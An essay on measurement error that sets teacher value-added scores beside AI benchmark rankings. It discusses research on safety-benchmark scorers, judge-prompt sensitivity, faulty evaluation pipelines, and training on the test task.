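Timing is a less likely explanation when the scores come from two parts of a single test. *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Teacher Effect Estimates to Different Mathematics Achievement Measures* (Lockwood, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2007) reports separate scores for middle school teachers on procedures and on problem solving. A typical teacher's two scores differed more than the teachers differed from one another. Switching parts also changed the scores more than switching statistical models did, even though the models adjusted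 for pupils' backgrounds to very different degrees.

The weights on the parts can therefore determine which teacher ranks higher. Suppose teacher A scores +8 on procedures and −2 on problem solving, while teacher B scores +1 and +4. With equal weights, A leads 3.0 to 2.5. If problem solving counts for 60 percent, B leads 2.8 to 2.0. Few parents or principals would know which weights the state had chosen.

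Teachers' effects can differ from one question to the next, too. One teacher may be better at teaching proportions than geometry, and so benefits from a test with many questions on proportions. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2025), in *Item-Level Heterogeneity in Value Added Models*, add this to the usual calculation of reliability:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_T}{V_T + \dfrac{V_{TI}}{n_I} + \dfrac{V_P}{n_P} + \dfrac{V_R}{n_I\, n_P}}$$

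V_T is the variance between teachers, V_TI the teacher-by-item variance, V_P the variance between pupils with the same teacher, and V_R the remaining variance. n_I is the number of items and n_P the number of pupils. The usual calculation has no separate term for V_TI / n_I and counts it as part of the real difference between teachers, so it overstates the reliability.

With invented variances of 1, 2, 10 and 20, in that order, and 20 pupils per teacher, the results are:

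| Items on the test | Reliability by the usual calculation | Reliability if the items could have been different |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The usual calculation gives the short test and the long one the same reliability, although the long one is clearly better.

Gilbert and colleagues applied their method to 16 sets of test results from eight American studies of children in kindergarten through fifth grade. The usual calculation overstated reliability by a median of 0.04. A few sets had much larger errors, which raised the average to 0.09. Five were off by 0.10 or more. Thirteen of the 16 sets grouped pupils by school rather than by class, so most of this evidence concerns schools' scores. State tests also tend to have many items, in which case Gilbert and colleagues say the error may be too small to matter in practice.

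Their result suggests that some of the movement McCaffrey and colleagues counted as temporary came from the questions. If so, a longer test would remove part of that movement without another year of waiting. The result does not mean that year-to-year correlations are too high, because state tests usually have new questions each year and the correlations already reflect that change.

### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

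Safety benchmarks can differ in their scorers as well as their prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts from the scorers in five benchmarks to see which matters more. All five benchmarks base their categories of harm on the usage policies of major AI companies, so one might expect them to agree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran 13 open models on each set of prompts and scored every response with all five scorers, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Each model answered each prompt only once, so when two scorers give different results for the same set of prompts, they have scored identical text.

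The table shows how the five scorers judged the responses to one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Responses it called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A grade of 4 or 5 out of 5 for complying with a request that breaks policy | about 29% |
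| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

Across the whole experiment, a model's unsafe rate varied with a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive.

A strict scorer that lowers every model's unsafe rate equally doesn't change the ranking, so these figures don't show how much the order changes. To measure that, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models in each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it called nearly everything unsafe. Gemma-2-9B-IT was always among the three safest models. Two models deliberately altered to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one model further trained for finance spanned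 nine rank positions, and two others, one for medicine and one for finance, spanned six each.

A regulator could therefore use almost any of these combinations to find a model with no safeguards, but not to choose between two ordinary models. The rank ranges reflect changes to both the prompt and the scorer, so they don't show which of the two affects the order more.

Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the correlation between different benchmarks' results for the same harm with the correlation between one benchmark's results for different harms. If the benchmarks are measuring the harm, the first correlation should be higher.

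| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

A model's rank on privacy depends more on which benchmark the tester picked than on how the model handles privacy. Scorers differed most on gray-area responses, such as an explanation of how people misuse surveillance cameras. Some scorers penalize such a response, while others allow it unless it gives usable steps. The comparison across benchmarks is exploratory because it matches harms by label, and two benchmarks may put quite different prompts under "privacy".

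### A reliability somewhere between 0 and 0.879

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Gringras estimated that a single safety score combining the four benchmarks has a reliability of 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879.

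By the bell-curve formula, a reliability of 0.251 means the combined score would put about 67 percent of pairs of models in the right order. It would do no better than chance at the bottom of the interval and would get about 89 percent of pairs right at the top.

The 60,112 evaluations probably leave so much uncertainty because they cover only six models and four benchmarks. More responses give a more precise score for each model on each benchmark, but reliability also depends on how much models differ in general, which is hard to estimate from only six. Even if a tester knew those six models' scores exactly, the true variance among models of that kind could be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 times the variance among the six, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With 50 models, the range would be 0.7 to 1.6 times.

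The interval is therefore not evidence that combined safety scores are either worthless or reliable. Gringras concludes only that the result does not justify using a single combined number to decide whether to release a model, and says that he has not shown the true reliability to be zero. Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe his work as finding near-zero agreement across benchmarks, which is a stronger claim than the October 2026 version supports.

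His other results give more direct reasons for caution. Making the same questions open-ended instead of multiple-choice raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 19.6 points and the score on the bias benchmark by 4.8 points. The same change lowered scores by 9.2 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test he included for comparison. A language model graded the open-ended answers, while a program extracted the multiple-choice ones, so the differences reflect the grading method as well as the question format.

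Benchmark choice explained 15.1 percent of the variation in outcomes, and the type of scaffold only 0.5 percent. Scaffolds can still affect rankings, because their effects on different models can cancel in the average. One scaffold splits up a question, gives the parts to separate workers and combines their answers. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy items by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The 35.6-point difference between these effects is nearly as large as the range of the models' scores on that benchmark, from 11 to 49 percent.

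### Small models and ambiguous answers

Many benchmarks give half a point to responses that are neither harmful nor clearly safe, such as a weak model's nonsense answer to a dangerous request. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran 26 small models on five suites of safety and bias tests and checked how much the rankings depend on that half point.

Suppose model A gives 35 percent safe answers, 55 percent ambiguous and 10 percent harmful, while model B gives 60 percent safe, 10 percent ambiguous and 30 percent harmful. Model B would rank first on a test that counts safe answers but second on one that counts harmful answers.

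| Treatment of ambiguous answers | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 35 | 60 | B |
| Half credit | 62.5 | 65 | B |
| Full credit | 90 | 70 | A |
| Leave them out | 78 | 67 | A |

All four treatments are defensible. B refuses more often, but A does harm less often, perhaps only because it can't follow the request.

On HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts that ask for harmful behavior, GPT-4o as judge labeled 55 percent of the small models' responses ambiguous. In a comparison of 16 of these models, a model's rank varied over an average range of 7.4 places depending on how those responses were treated. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short, plainly dangerous requests, only 6 percent of responses were ambiguous and the average range was 0.75 places. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the average range was 4.5 places on HarmBench and 1.2 on Simple Safety Tests.

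The best model also differed between suites. Gemma 2 2B did well on HarmBench, while a Llama 3.2 model scored highest on Simple Safety Tests. These results may not carry over to the leading models, since Shaik and colleagues found far fewer ambiguous answers among larger models on one of the same suites. Their advice to publish the share of ambiguous answers next to the average would take a tester no extra work, whatever the model's size.

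### Capability tests with faulty settings

Scores can be disputed even on capability benchmarks, which often have an answer key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found that the software between the question and the score could matter more than the model's knowledge.

| Benchmark and model | What went wrong | Original score | Score after the fix |
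|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | The test stopped at the first line break, before the model had finished reasoning | 0% | 85.9% |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | The limit on answer length was below the provider's minimum, so every request failed | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| CTI-Bench (finding a flaw's root cause), Gemma-4 | The test ignored 998 of 1,000 answers that it couldn't read | 100% | 70.9% |

Berriche and colleagues then ran all the benchmarks with the same rules for prompts, answer length, answer extraction and scoring, and left the questions and correct answers unchanged. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose on all eight. On the computer security part of MMLU, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, and all four models specialized for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. A company that bought one of those models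 because of its original rank might have been misled by how the test was run.

The computer security test has only 100 questions, so the shifts in rank could be due to chance. Berriche and colleagues checked this by redrawing the questions 5,000 times. Every shift of three or more places, on any of the benchmarks, kept its direction in at least 97.7 percent of the draws. Other testers could still reasonably choose different rules. For example, Berriche and colleagues use a language model to judge the answers, and another tester might use a different judge or give partial credit.

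Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, include tasks in which models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify the group behind an attack. They ranked only about 65 percent of model pairs in the same order for rating severity and 62 percent for identifying groups. Much of the difference came from scoring rules, such as whether to accept "FancyBear" as a name for APT28. Yet a single strong-to-weak dimension explained 95 percent of the variation in scores across all 23 tasks in the audit. Tests can thus give similar rankings overall but order particular pairs of models differently.

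### Punctuation and wording

Models can change order because of details unrelated to the skill a test is supposed to measure. Many tests show the model a few worked examples before the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates those examples, trying 30 options, including commas, hashtags and line breaks. On MMLU, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. A tester could put any of the models first by choosing the separator.

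The gap between the best and worst of 30 separators exaggerates what an ordinary tester would see. GPT-4o scored 79 percent with its best separator and 33 percent with its worst, a question mark, but it averaged 69 percent over all 30. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive. Still, a developer who wanted a better rank could have tried all 30 and published the best score. Telling the model which separator to expect reduced the problem and raised Qwen's score by 14 points.

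The wording of a judge's instructions can have a similar effect. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote four paraphrases of each set of instructions and gave all five versions to five judge models. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect. Agreement was 0.89 when a judge repeated its work with the same wording, but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. In some cases, changing the wording reversed the order of the models under test.

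Some of the paraphrases differ slightly in meaning. One asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. But when Subasic and colleagues gave the different wordings to ten human annotators, agreement was 0.80, so people mostly ignored the differences that changed the models' verdicts. The model judges were most consistent when deciding whether an answer stuck to the evidence (0.69) and much less consistent when grading open-ended answers (0.28).

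These results suggest that model judges may be less steady than they appear. Ayyagari's main judge produced the same top five in ten repeated runs, but all the runs used the same instructions. Averaging over several wordings helps more than repeating one, as in Kishore's simulation, and Subasic and colleagues found that a selective version of this averaging gave most of the benefit for about twice the cost of a single wording.

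### When tests are right to disagree

Two tests can rank teachers or AI models differently because they measure different things, which is a reason to run both. A teacher can be good at teaching procedures and poor at teaching problem solving, or the reverse. A regulator worried about instructions for weapons needs a scorer that checks for specific harmful details, like JailbreakBench's, while a company that makes a homework helper for children may prefer HarmEval's broader test of ethical concern.

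This defense covers only part of the evidence. Putting a question mark between examples, or changing when a test is given, can reorder models or teachers without changing the skill being tested, and that reordering is error. The faults that Berriche and colleagues corrected are mostly of this kind, since none of the eight benchmarks were designed to test whether models follow a format. Most of the disagreement among Papay's reading tests also seems to be error, because differences in content did not explain it.

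If two safety benchmarks do measure different things, a developer who uses that to explain a bad result on one can't also use a good result on the other to call the model safe in general. As in generalizability theory, disagreement between the benchmarks counts as error when the claim is about safety in general, though it does no harm to a claim about what one benchmark measures.

People choosing between two tests can compare each with the result they care about. This is rarely possible with safety benchmarks because serious harm is uncommon and hard to trace to a model. Schools have value-added scores, which are a closer substitute for the result they care about.

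Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used those scores to check how well language models judge teaching. They gave 16 models transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons and had them rate seven aspects of the teaching, such as how the teacher corrected pupils' mistakes. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video, and value-added scores were available for the teachers. For each pair of lessons, Hardy and Kim checked whether a model's ratings put them in the same order as the experts' ratings, and in the same order as the teachers' value-added scores.

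The models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with the value-added scores. In many cases, their ratings were higher for lessons from classes that had learned less. The models also agreed with one another more than with the experts. Using only the ratings on which three models agreed often weakened the match with pupils' learning, as did giving more weight to models that did well on a benchmark of teaching knowledge. The models seem to rate teaching by similar standards, and a vote among them can't correct a mistake they all make.

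Value-added scores are noisy and summarize a year of learning, while each transcript covers part of one lesson. Both facts would weaken any agreement between the scores and ratings based on the transcripts. Random noise would pull that agreement toward zero but would not by itself make it repeatedly negative, though a bias in the value-added scores might. The experts may also recognize good teaching that a mathematics test doesn't measure. In that case, the models would be failing to judge teaching quality, which the scores don't fully measure either.

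A district might well choose a rating tool by how closely it agrees with experts, because a company can measure that in weeks, while measuring learning gains takes a year. On Hardy and Kim's evidence, the tool that agrees most with experts would be no more likely than the others to identify the classes where pupils learn most.

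## Whether a teacher's score measures the teacher

If a teacher gets pupils with the same hidden advantages every year, part of her score reflects those advantages, and neither more years of data nor a second test is likely to reveal this. Economists have argued since 2008 about how much this distorts the scores, and the debate has led to several ways to check for it.

### Effects on the past

A fifth-grade teacher can't affect how much her pupils learned in fourth grade, before she taught them. If a value-added model shows such an effect, its estimate must reflect something other than her teaching, such as how the school chose her class. Jesse Rothstein (2008) applied this check to three widely used models, using records from North Carolina, in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, which the Quarterly Journal of Economics published in 2010. All three models failed, because fifth-grade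 teachers appeared to have large effects on fourth-grade gains.

Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the "Rothstein Test"*, report that future teachers' apparent effects on students' past scores, which are impossible, had a spread 45 to 75 percent as large as that of teachers' real effects, after an adjustment for chance. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about once in 1,000 tries for the model with the strongest evidence, and about once in six for the model with the weakest.

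Rothstein worries mainly about things that change from year to year. A model can account for a pupil's fixed traits by comparing the pupil with himself in other years. But suppose a boy has an unusually good year in fourth grade, and the principal therefore puts him in the fifth-grade class for strong pupils. If he slips back to his usual level, the model attributes the drop to his fifth-grade teacher. In North Carolina, pupils who beat their predicted score one year tended to fall short of it the next, with a correlation of about −0.2, although errors in the test scores can also produce some of this pattern.

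Koedel and Betts (2009), in *Does Student Sorting Invalidate Value-Added Models of Teacher Effectiveness?*, repeated the check in San Diego and confirmed Rothstein's result for scores based on a single year. When they used a more detailed model and several classes per teacher, the impossible effects were no longer distinguishable from chance. A principal may give the most troublesome pupils to one teacher this year and to a colleague the next, so the unfairness averages out. Koedel and Betts concluded that one or two years of data may be too little to judge a new teacher, which is a problem for any plan to dismiss beginners early.

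### False alarms and missed bias

Goldhaber and Chaplin replied that a model can fail Rothstein's check even when its scores are right. For example, schools may place pupils by their scores from two years earlier because last spring's results arrive too late, or keep some classmates together from one year to the next. Either practice links fifth-grade teachers to their pupils' past scores. But if a pupil's past affects this year's progress only through last year's score, which the model already includes, the teachers' scores are still unbiased.

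The check can raise a false alarm even when a school places pupils only by last year's score. Suppose a school puts the top quarter of its fourth-graders in Ms. Lee's fifth-grade class. The version of the check that Goldhaber and Chaplin examine uses a straight line to predict third-grade scores from fourth-grade scores. If the real relationship is slightly curved, the line might predict third-grade scores that are 2 points too low for the top quarter. Those pupils all have Ms. Lee, so she appears to have raised their third-grade scores by 2 points, two years before she taught them.

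Goldhaber and Chaplin confirmed this with simulated schools, where they knew each teacher's true effect. When they assigned pupils to teachers partly by last year's score and partly at random, the model failed the check even though its scores matched the true effects almost perfectly, apart from chance error. In a version with 200 pupils per teacher, the false effects were still about half as large as the real ones. Rothstein found a similar ratio, so his result may be weak evidence of how biased the scores are.

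The model can also fail when a lottery assigns the teachers. If a school groups pupils by their previous classrooms and then draws lots to decide which teacher gets each group, the comparison of teachers is fair, but the groups still differ in their pasts.

The check can also miss real bias. Some parents might hire a tutor for the first time in fifth grade and also ask for a particular teacher. Their children's earlier scores would not reveal this. In two simulations with a hidden factor of this kind, the model passed the check, but the correlation between estimated and true effects fell to 0.60 and 0.47, even after an adjustment for chance error. Rothstein acknowledged that a biased model could pass his check, and that failing it does not prove bias.

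His result still shows that schools sort pupils in ways related to their past achievement, which makes bias possible. Goldhaber and Chaplin accept that sorting will cause some bias if good years tend to precede bad ones, as they did in North Carolina. When they simulated that case, the estimated effects still had a correlation of 0.99 with the true effects after the same adjustment. But they had to invent the rule for sorting pupils, and real principals may use information that the rule leaves out.

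### Assigning classes by lottery

The most direct test of whether a score measures the teacher is to assign her a class at random. Kane and Staiger (2008), in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, did this with 78 pairs of elementary classes in Los Angeles, with 3,194 pupils in total. Each principal drew up two class lists for two teachers of the same grade, and had to be equally happy for either teacher to get either list. The district then randomly chose which teacher got which list.

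Kane and Staiger had calculated each teacher's value-added score using data from earlier years, when principals assigned pupils in the usual way. If one teacher's score was 10 points higher than her colleague's, her randomly assigned class should finish the year 10 points ahead on average. They summarized the results as a coefficient, the actual difference between classes per point of predicted difference. A coefficient of 1 means the scores predict correctly on average, and a lower one means they exaggerate the differences between teachers.

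When Kane and Staiger ranked teachers by raw class averages, about half of the predicted difference between teachers disappeared under random assignment. The coefficient was 0.51 in mathematics and 0.42 in English, where 1 would mean that the predicted differences held in full on average. When they adjusted for pupils' earlier scores, they could no longer distinguish the coefficient from 1. The version that also adjusted for the average characteristics of the class predicted best, explaining just over half of the differences between teachers during the experiment.

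The experiment has some gaps. Nineteen other pairs dropped out on the day of the swap, but about half of them had swapped lists, so this probably didn't distort the result. About 15 percent of pupils had a different teacher by the spring test. If they had all moved to the other class in their pair, the difference between the classes would have shrunk by 30 percent. All the teachers had at least three years of experience. The principals' condition probably excluded teachers who always get an unusual kind of class, and their scores may be the most biased.

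*Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) used random assignment on a larger scale. It was part of the Gates-funded Measures of Effective Teaching project, which recruited 3,000 volunteer teachers, according to CommonWealth Beacon. The research center J-PAL reports that for each point of predicted difference between teachers, pupils' scores on state tests actually differed by 0.96 points. On other tests, which asked pupils to write and apply concepts, the figure was 0.66, so about a third of the predicted difference did not appear.

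The 0.96 tests more than value-added scores, because the prediction also used classroom observations and pupil surveys. Pupils moved between classes in this experiment too. *A Review of the Latest Gates MET Study* (Ravitch, 2013) quotes the summary of a review by Rothstein, which says that so many pupils left their assigned teachers that the moves compromised the experiment. Researchers can correct for such moves, but the result then depends on assumptions about why pupils moved as well as on the lottery.

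Both experiments compared teachers within the same school. J-PAL notes that further research is needed to show whether the measures also work for comparing teachers in different schools, as a district-wide ranking does.

### When teachers change schools

In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) defend a test they introduced in 2014 with records from New York City. The test uses the ordinary movement of teachers between schools and grades instead of a lottery. Suppose a school has four fourth-grade teachers with classes of equal size, and a teacher with a value-added score of +0.20 is replaced by one with a score of zero. The average value-added score of the grade's teachers falls by 0.05. If the scores measure teaching, the next year's fourth-graders should do 0.05 worse than this year's.

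The test compares whole grades from one year to another, so it doesn't matter which pupils in a grade got which teacher. Chetty and colleagues also left those two years out when calculating each teacher's score, so that one lucky class couldn't raise both the prediction and the result. The test assumes that a school's intake doesn't change at the same time as its staff. If good teachers leave just as a neighborhood gets poorer, the test will count the effect of poverty as an effect of losing those teachers.

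Chetty and colleagues found that pupils' scores changed by about 0.96 points for each point of change in the teachers' average. The shortfall from 1 is the *forecast bias*:

$$\text{forecast bias} = 1 - \frac{\text{actual change in pupils' scores}}{\text{change predicted from teachers' scores}}$$

Their estimate was therefore about 4 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of the teachers had earned their scores in other schools, so this is also some evidence that scores carry over between schools.

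### Right on average and wrong for individuals

A score with no forecast bias can still be wrong for every teacher. In this invented example, each teacher has so many years of data that chance error has vanished:

| Teacher | True effect | Pupils' hidden advantage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | −3 | +6 |
| B | +3 | +3 | +6 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| D | −9 | +3 | −6 |

Teachers A and B both have a score of +6, and their true effects average +6. The other two both have a score of −6, and their true effects average −6. The scores predict each pair's average exactly, so a district that kept A and B would gain what it expected. But the scores don't show that A is 6 points better than B.

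Chetty and colleagues call this second kind of error *teacher-level bias*, and say the question being asked determines which kind matters. Forecast bias matters when a district wants to know how much its pupils would gain if it selected teachers by their scores, because a forecast bias of 10 percent reduces that gain by 10 percent. A teacher who wants to know whether her own rating is fair needs an estimate of teacher-level bias. The New York study estimated only forecast bias, and the Los Angeles coefficient likewise shows whether predictions are right on average.

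With one more assumption, that pupils' hidden advantages are unrelated to how good their teachers are, the typical error from those advantages can be calculated from the forecast bias, b. It is √(b / (1 − b)) times the typical difference between teachers' true effects. A forecast bias of 4.3 percent then means an error 0.21 times as large as that difference, and a bias of 14 percent means an error 0.40 times as large. A forecast bias that looks small can therefore be important for an individual teacher. The assumption does not hold in the table, where better teachers tend to have harder pupils and the errors are substantial even with no forecast bias.

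### Rothstein's replication

Rothstein, who refereed the 2014 work, repeated the New York analysis with North Carolina data and got similar results. He then raised several objections, which Chetty and colleagues answered in their 2017 reply.

Rothstein objects to how Chetty and colleagues handled missing scores. They had no usable score for 16 percent of the teacher observations in New York, because some teachers stayed only a year or two, and they left those teachers out. Rothstein filled in the missing scores with estimates and found more bias. Chetty and colleagues respond that filling them in creates errors that look like bias. They point to studies in New York, North Carolina and Los Angeles that found no sign of forecast bias in schools with no missing scores. Rothstein considers those results too imprecise. Their standard error was about 4 percentage points, so a bias of several points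 is still possible, but Chetty and colleagues say the results are precise enough to rule out Rothstein's estimates.

Rothstein also applied a version of his original idea, that new teachers can't change the scores their pupils earned before they arrived. He found that when staff changes raised the average value-added score of a grade's teachers, the incoming pupils' earlier scores tended to be higher too. This would happen if stronger pupils arrived at the same time as stronger teachers. Chetty and colleagues answer that it can also happen when the pupils are no stronger, because a run of good results at a school for some reason other than teaching raises both the pupils' earlier scores and the value-added scores of teachers who were already there.

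They checked this explanation by leaving out teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before. The link with earlier scores fell from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052, while the estimate of forecast bias hardly changed. This seems a good answer to most of the objection. Rothstein also found that changes in teachers' scores in North Carolina were related to the share of pupils from poor families, and adjusting for such characteristics lowered his estimate by 3.5 percentage points. Errors in past test scores can't explain that relationship as easily, but Chetty and colleagues found no similar relationship with parents' income in New York.

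Chetty and colleagues describe how much of the difference between teachers' scores reflects real effects on pupils under each analysis:

| Analysis | Share reflecting real effects |
|---|---|
| New York, original estimate | 95.7% |
| North Carolina, adjusted for earlier scores | 93.3% |
| North Carolina, with missing scores also filled in | 86.0% |

Using the lowest figure instead of the highest would reduce the expected gain from selecting teachers by about a tenth, which Chetty and colleagues argue is too small to affect whether the scores should be used. Rothstein replies that the difference looks larger when converted into errors for individual teachers, as in the calculation above. Chetty and colleagues object to the assumptions behind that conversion, but acknowledge that their own research doesn't measure teacher-level bias and that the bias could be even worse than Rothstein suggests.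 They want new experiments to measure it directly.

The two sides also disagree about whether high-scoring teachers help pupils later in life. Kane and Staiger found that about half of a teacher's effect on test scores disappeared each year after pupils left the class. But Chetty and colleagues found that pupils of high-scoring teachers in New York were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults. Rothstein's preferred estimates for high school graduation and college plans were about 30 percent smaller than those from the New York method, and he considers the long-run effects indistinguishable from zero. Chetty and colleagues reply that one of his tests, which compares grades as their staff changes, is too imprecise to rule out either zero or effects larger than those in New York.

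Both sides had a stake in the debate by then. Chetty had agreed to be an expert witness in *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit over teachers' job protections, and Rothstein testified for the defense.

### Effects on height

*Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) reports value-added scores for height, which teachers can't plausibly affect, using measurements of New York City fourth- and fifth-graders. In fourth grade, a teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add 0.22 standard deviations to her pupils' height, or about two-thirds of an inch. The figure for mathematics was 0.29.

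It would be easy to conclude that schools sort pupils by height, or by something related to it, and that the same sorting biases the mathematics scores. Bitler and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it:

| | Height | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that sort fourth-grade classes by earlier results | 10% | 65% |
| Schools that keep matching similar pupils to the same teachers | 8% | 33% |
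| Correlation between a teacher's effects in successive years | −0.17 to 0.00 | 0.44 to 0.59 |

A teacher whose pupils grew unusually fast one year was no more likely to have fast-growing pupils the next. Teachers' estimated effects on pupils' height were also mostly unrelated to their effects on test scores.

Sampling error explains only a small part of the height effects. When Bitler and colleagues shuffled pupils among teachers at random 499 times, the average spread of the estimated effects was 0.05. The rest must come from something that a whole class shares for one year. Perhaps a gym teacher measured the pupils in one class with their shoes on, although a national survey with trained measurers produced a similar pattern.

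A calculation that can't separate a teacher's lasting effect from one-year class effects will count both as the teacher's effect. The correct weight for shrinking a one-year score is its stability, P / (P + C + E), where C includes the one-year class effects. Suppose that for height, P is 0, C is 0.04 and E is 0.01. The correct weight is then zero, so every teacher should get the same score. A simpler calculation that treats the 0.04 as teacher variance gives a weight of 0.04/0.05, so it keeps 80 percent of each teacher's one-year score even though none of that score reflects a lasting effect.

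When Bitler and colleagues separated teachers' lasting effects from single-year variation, the effects on height fell to zero or to no more than chance would produce. The effects on mathematics and reading remained, at about 0.09 to 0.20. The study is a strong warning about single-year scores, which districts often use to judge how a teacher is doing now. It is much weaker evidence about sorting. Schools rarely assign students to classes by height, so the absence of lasting height effects can't show that mathematics scores are free of bias from the ways schools do assign them.

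### Stable scores with a stable bias

The height effects were easy to expose because they didn't last from one year to the next. Bias that returns every year is harder to find, and it could arise in the third of New York schools that keep assigning similar pupils to the same teachers. Matching pupils by earlier mathematics scores may not bias the results, since the models adjust for those scores. But the same schools may also match pupils by motivation or help at home, which the models can't adjust for because they aren't in the records. Koedel and Betts's remedy of averaging scores over several years works if principals rotate difficult pupils among teachers, but not if they give them to the same teacher each year.

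In that case, averaging over more years makes the scores more stable but doesn't remove the bias. In the earlier example (P = 10, C = 6, E = 16), suppose that only 86 percent of the persistent part reflects teaching, as in Rothstein's least favorable estimate, and the rest comes from pupils' hidden advantages. With one year of data, stability is 0.31, and 27 percent of the variation in scores reflects teachers' lasting effects. With ten years, stability rises to 0.82 and that share rises to 70 percent. With unlimited data, the ranking would never change, but 14 percent of the variation would still come from pupils' hidden advantages.

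A district could detect this by occasionally assigning classes at random and comparing the results with its predictions, as Kane and Staiger did.

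## Whether a model's rank measures the model

Most leaderboards give every model the same questions, so they have no direct counterpart to the sorting of pupils that worried Rothstein. The closest parallels seem to be that some developers train their models for the test more than others do, and that some get more tries at it.

Adding more questions will not remove the advantages of better preparation or access, because both push scores in one direction. Testers usually assume that the gap between a score and true ability is random and averages out. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption fails for AI, because a question's wording, the model's settings and the surrounding context shift scores systematically.

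### Practice for the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish two kinds of preparation. Training on the test data means the model has seen the questions themselves, which everyone regards as a violation. Training on the test task means the developer used knowledge of the test to shape the training, for example by adding many multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues consider this second kind acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

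Tailoring a model to benchmarks can be indirect. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training text partly by checking which mixtures did well on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. The method scores a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a classifier to predict those scores for billions of other documents, and uses the predictions to filter the training text.

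To see how much such practice matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which are models trained to predict text and not yet adapted into assistants. They split them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report this kind of practice, and fitted this equation:

$$\text{accuracy} = r + a \cdot \max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N$$

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the amount of training computation, and c is the point at which a model starts to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

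The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU or 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead disappeared.

This could mean that the newer models had more practice, or that fine-tuning hides real differences. To find out which, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the suspected bias on purpose by giving practice to copies of a set of older models. They then compared the copies with the originals.

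| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | under 1 | under 1 |
| Practiced copies over untouched older models | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice | under 1 | under 1 |

Practice alone produced a lead much like the one the newer models had, and equal practice removed it. Practice is therefore enough to explain the lead, though the newer models may also have had other advantages.

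A second experiment makes memorized answers an unlikely explanation. The newer models had no significant lead on two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense), in their usual "cloze" format. In this format, the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. When the researchers turned the same questions into multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats.

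Practice also distorted comparisons between developers. Initially, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing on either test. After equal practice, all three families performed about equally well for the computation used to train them. A company that planned to fine-tune a model would have had little reason to prefer Qwen.

### How far equal practice makes rankings agree

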